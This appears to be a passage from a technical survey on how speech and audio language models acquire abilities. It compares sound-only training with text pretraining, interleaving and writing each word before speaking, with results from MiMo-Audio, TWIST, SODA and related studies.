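Music is a better candidate because harmony, rhythm and recurring themes follow rules that a model can learn from the sound itself. YuE evidently learnt something about musical keys this way. Voices also have structure that a transcript leaves out. To copy a new speaker's voice from examples, Xiaomi's model needed tokens that kept more than the words. The acoustic detail that slows the learning of language therefore also makes possible some skills the model was not trained for.

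None of these studies directly compares how much a model can learn from sound and from video. Researchers could run a musical equivalent of the cube experiment by choosing a rule, such as playing a phrase backwards and three semitones higher, and training one model on written notes and another on recordings of many instruments. Comparing the computation each model needs to learn the rule would show how much the density of sound adds, without the differences in content that complicate comparisons of speech with text.

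## Whether the abilities of sound models come from sound or from text

Speech models that answer questions or translate have usually learnt from a lot of text as well as from recordings. If a model can answer exam questions aloud because it began as a text model, the ability was transferred from text rather than learnt from sound. The jump in Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio is less surprising if the model already had the knowledge from text, because learning to speak existing knowledge is a smaller step than acquiring it from recordings.

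### How text gets into a speech model

Developers bring in text in four main ways:

- They start from a finished text model, keep its parameters and continue training on sound.
- They mix text into the training data. In interleaved training, a sentence switches partway through between written words and sound tokens, so the model has to continue a written phrase in speech or a spoken one in writing.
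- They add written descriptions of recordings, covering things like the speaker's mood or the background noise.
- They have the model write the words of its reply while it speaks, so that the sound follows text the model has just produced.

MiMo-Audio uses all four. It began as MiMo-7B-Base, a text model. Its two training stages then added 3.8 trillion text tokens and the same number of sound tokens. Xiaomi also trained a separate captioning model to describe the voice, emotional style and background of each recording.

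When MiMo-Audio speaks, it alternates five text tokens with five steps of sound until the text is finished, then produces the remaining sound. According to *MiMo-Audio*, this improves the quality of the speech. Five text tokens are enough for about 1.25 seconds of ordinary speech, but five steps of sound last only 0.8 seconds, so the text gets further ahead of the speech with each round. The model finishes writing an exam answer of up to five tokens before it makes any sound. If Xiaomi used this method in its few-shot tests, the model was reading its written answers aloud.

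### What text could explain in MiMo-Audio

| Few-shot task | What text could supply | What the model must learn from sound |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken exam questions | The facts and the reasoning | Recognising the question and pronouncing the answer |
| Translating English speech into Chinese | Both languages and how they correspond | Recognising and pronouncing the words |
| Changing emotion or speed | Names for emotions and styles, from the descriptions | How an angry or hurried voice sounds |
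| Removing noise | The words, and descriptions that mention noise | Separating a voice from its background |
| Voice conversion | The words of the sentence | The target speaker's voice |

What MiMo-Audio learned from text could explain most of its exam result. It did almost as well with spoken questions and answers as with written ones, so it mainly had to avoid losing knowledge when understanding spoken questions and answering aloud.

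Text explains voice conversion much less well. A transcript contains no information about the voice, and a description such as "a deep, hoarse male voice" fits thousands of people. The model has to get the target voice from the recordings in the prompt.

However, the text model may have helped even here. To convert a voice from examples, the model must also detect the pattern shared by all 16 pairs, and text models can already continue patterns in a prompt. MiMo-Audio may have applied a few-shot skill learnt from text to audio tokens. Testing this would require a version trained from random parameters, and Xiaomi doesn't report one.

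### Starting from a text model

Starting from a text model can help even if all later training uses sound. *Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2023) introduced TWIST, which keeps a text model's weights but replaces its text-token embeddings with random embeddings for speech tokens. Models that started this way and trained on a tenth of the speech data did as well as or better than models that started from random weights and trained on all of it. A 350-million-parameter model using TWIST also reached the same loss as one started from random weights in about a quarter of the training steps.

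Starting from an image model gave worse results than starting from random parameters. So not all earlier training helps, and text presumably helps because it has more in common with speech than images do.

The gains in language skill were small, though. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, starting from a text model raised the score on the spoken grammar test from 56.5% to 57.0%. The largest TWIST model, with 13 billion parameters, chose the right ending to a spoken story 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 79.9% for human listeners. Hassid and colleagues say they "did not observe major semantic knowledge transfer".

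Manakul and colleagues repeated the comparison using training data that contained both speech and text. They trained SODA models on 500 billion tokens, starting some from random parameters and others from Qwen3, an open text model.

| Test | 600 million, random start | 600 million, Qwen3 start | 1.7 billion, random start | 1.7 billion, Qwen3 start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, words wrong | 10.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 17.3% |
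| Reading aloud, words wrong | 7.6% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| Acoustic consistency | 70.1% | 70.7% | 70.6% | 70.3% |
| Spoken words | 58.9% | 59.1% | 60.6% | 60.3% |
| Written words | 73.1% | 77.0% | 74.7% | 79.2% |
| Written text (HellaSwag) | 35.8% | 36.3% | 44.5% | 47.1% |

Models that started from Qwen3 and models that started from random weights performed nearly the same on acoustic consistency and spoken words, so they evidently learnt these skills during the new training. The randomly started models never matched the others on written text, so training mostly on sound did not substitute for what Qwen3 had learnt from text.

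The transcription result is harder to interpret. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model that started from a text model was already behind after 10,000 steps, getting 29.2% of words wrong compared with 19.7% for the model that didn't. But the runs that started from Qwen3 were unstable. In the smaller one, the loss spiked and the transcription error rose from 21% to 34%. Manakul and colleagues could do only one run of each kind, and they think different training settings might have prevented the instability. The comparison therefore doesn't show that starting from a text model generally harms transcription.

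### What the translation test measured

SODA's translation test seems to show more clearly that an ability came from sound. After all three models were fine-tuned on speech in 21 languages, the one that started from text-trained weights translated Spanish no better than the one that started from random weights, while SODA did far better than both. Manakul and colleagues conclude that SODA's advantage came from audio pretraining.

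But SODA's pretraining also included transcripts and web text. The fine-tuned models also used text as an intermediate step, writing down the Spanish sentence and then its English translation before speaking. The model that started from text probably lacked a good link between sound and words, which would have left it without a good transcript to translate. The preliminary SODA model did even better, which fits this explanation because its pretraining had included Spanish speech.

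The test gives better evidence about voices. Similarity to the original speaker was 0.349 for the model that started from random weights, 0.375 for the one that started from a text model, and 0.466 for SODA. Written words don't specify a particular voice, so most of SODA's improvement must have come from training on recordings.

### Sentences that switch between speech and writing

Interleaved training can improve a model's speech even when the test contains no text. Maimon and colleagues trained the half-billion-parameter text model Qwen2.5 with and without interleaving. The interleaved version did better on tests of meaning after about 720 million tokens, and its lead seemed to grow with more training. A weaker text model needed much more training to benefit.

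They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which can be compared with the largest speech-only model of Cuervo and Marxer:

| | Speech only | Interleaved, with a text start |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 823 million | 7 billion |
| Training tokens | 82 billion | 15 billion |
| Spoken grammar | 61.3% | 59.8% |
| Story Cloze | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| Topic Cloze | 78.0% | 88.3% |

The interleaved model used less than twice as much computation as the other model, as estimated by the $6ND$ rule. It was much better at choosing sensible endings to stories but slightly worse on grammar. Text apparently helped most with meaning, although the models also differed in size and training data.

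These figures leave out the computation used to train the original text model. Maimon and colleagues justify this by saying that such models are widely available, which is reasonable for a developer planning a budget. But leaving out that computation makes the speech model seem to scale better than it would if it were trained from scratch.

The transfer was also incomplete. When Maimon and colleagues used several voices for the Story Cloze test, the finished model scored 60.3% on spoken stories and 72.5% on the same stories in writing. The original text model had scored 75.1%.

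### Written words inside the network

An interleaved model may convert speech into something like text internally. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, examined this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activity in an earlier layer. This shows which token the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.

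As a 3-billion-parameter model processed speech, its first layers favoured sound tokens, its middle layers text tokens, and its last layers sound tokens again. When the researchers played "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the written word "London" appeared in the middle layers, although nobody had trained the model to transcribe speech.

The researchers then trained versions of the model from different starting points and on different data. They counted how often the correct written word was among the ten most probable tokens in any layer while the model processed the spoken word.

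| Start | Training data | Spoken words found in written form |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | Speech, text and interleaved sentences (one third) | 48.8% |
| Text model | Speech, text and interleaved sentences (five sixths) | 2.7% |
| Text model | Speech and text, without interleaving | 3.8% |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2% |
| Random | Speech, text and interleaved sentences (one third) | 2.2% |

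This internal transcription therefore required both starting from a text model and interleaving, though too much interleaving largely removed it. The model was not trained to do it, but the skill depends heavily on text.

Models with more internal words also did better at choosing true spoken statements over false ones (rank correlation 0.70). Sternberg and colleagues did not test whether the internal words caused the better answers. They could test this by replacing a word such as "London" with another city inside the network and checking whether the spoken answer changed.

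### Writing each word before saying it

The benefit of text also depends on how a model uses it while generating speech. In *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions*, Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) trained several models on the same 21,300 hours of speech, starting each from the same 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. They gave each model the beginning of a recording to continue, then transcribed the continuations and measured the perplexity of the transcripts. Perplexity is lower, and therefore better, when another text model assigns the words a higher probability.

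| Method | Perplexity of what the model said |
|---|---|
| Speech only | 151.7 |
| Interleaved speech and text | 164.1 |
| Writing each word before saying it | 58.9 |
| The same, with extra training to preserve the text model's abilities | 51.0 |
| Real speech | 43.8 |

All these models started from a text model, so that alone was not enough to produce fluent language. Writing each word before speaking it made the largest difference. Interleaving didn't help here, perhaps because that model was trained on only about half as much speech in the same number of steps.

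Chou and colleagues also tested factual knowledge. They played each model the beginning of a factual statement and counted the example as correct if any of five spoken continuations contained the answer. MiMo-Audio scored 49.5%. Three models trained without text supervision scored below 6%, including an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-Mimi, which is built on the Llama 3 text model. The models differed in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to text supervision alone. But Llama-Mimi's low score suggests that a model can lose access to facts it learned from text when later training uses only sound.

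MiMo-Audio's result is also much less impressive than its exam score. A text model with 1.7 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as MiMo-Audio, completed 86.6% of the same statements in writing. Multiple-choice questions with solved examples may help a speech model use what it learnt from text.

For emotion, by contrast, text gave no clear advantage, while acoustic detail seemed to matter a lot. Chou and colleagues used 96 sets of recordings in which a happy, a sad and an angry voice said the same neutral words, and a classifier judged whether each model continued in the same emotion. The speech-only model succeeded 55.9% of the time and the one that wrote each word first 57.7%, a difference within the margin of error. The large Llama-Mimi scored 60.3%, ahead of MiMo-Audio's 48.2%. Two models whose tokens discard most acoustic detail scored about 34%, close to guessing. All these scores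 depend on a single classifier.

### Text models that make sound by writing code

A text model can produce sound without sound tokens by writing a program that calculates the waveform. For example, a simple imitation of a struck note adds up several fading sine waves:

$$s(t)=\sum_k a_k e^{-d_k t}\sin(2\pi k f t)$$

Here $f$ is the pitch, $a_k$ sets the loudness of each wave, and $d_k$ sets how quickly it fades. A model can learn formulas like this from text about acoustics and from published code.

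In *Probing Audio-Generation Capabilities of Text-Based Language Models*, Anbazhagan, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B to write such programs in Python. They described 1,500 musical notes by pitch, loudness, instrument and character. Many programs failed to run, but GPT-4 produced 919 sound files and Llama 1,163. For six of the ten instruments, the typical result was moderately close to the real notes, with roughly the right pitch but without the instrument's character. Mallets, keyboards and organs were best, while most wind instruments were poor.

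Everyday sounds such as alarm clocks and knocking were much harder. The models produced 533 clips, and an automatic classifier matched 119 of them, or 22%, to the intended sound. But it compared each clip with only five possible sounds, so random choice would have matched about 20%. The score is therefore hardly evidence of success, although the researchers heard some recognisable features in clips the classifier got wrong. When asked for single spoken words, the models produced none successfully.

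GPT-4o, which had been trained on audio, did only slightly better on notes and no better on everyday sounds. Training on recordings evidently doesn't enable a model to write programs that reproduce them. All three models are old, and newer ones write much better code, so they may do better on these tasks. Still, the results suggest that models learn much more from text about the features of sound that people can easily put into words or formulas, such as pitch, than about the details that make up a voice.

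### Abilities shown to come from sound alone

Researchers can show that an ability comes from sound alone only by starting from random parameters and leaving out transcripts, written descriptions and other text supervision. The best evidence from such models concerns acoustic skills. In SODA's comparison of token types, a model without text did about as well on acoustic consistency as one with text. Apple's speech-only models learnt to produce speech whose estimated sound quality matched that of real recordings.

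Models can also learn some language from sound alone. The SODA variant trained only on semantic tokens scored well above chance on tests of spoken words and somewhat above chance on grammar. Speech-only models can often pick the story ending that fits the topic, but they are much worse at picking the one that makes sense. AudioLM learnt to continue piano pieces without training on sheet music.

These skills are all close to the models' training task of predicting how a recording continues. None of the experiments shows any of these skills appearing suddenly with scale. Without help from text, none of these speech models has shown broad factual knowledge, reliable translation or the ability to learn a new task from examples in the prompt.

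Voice conversion in MiMo-Audio comes closest to being an unexpected ability that depends mainly on sound. To find out whether sound alone is enough to produce it, Xiaomi could train a model with the same design from random parameters, using the same recordings and a tokenizer trained without transcripts. It could then give this model the same 16 pairs of voices.
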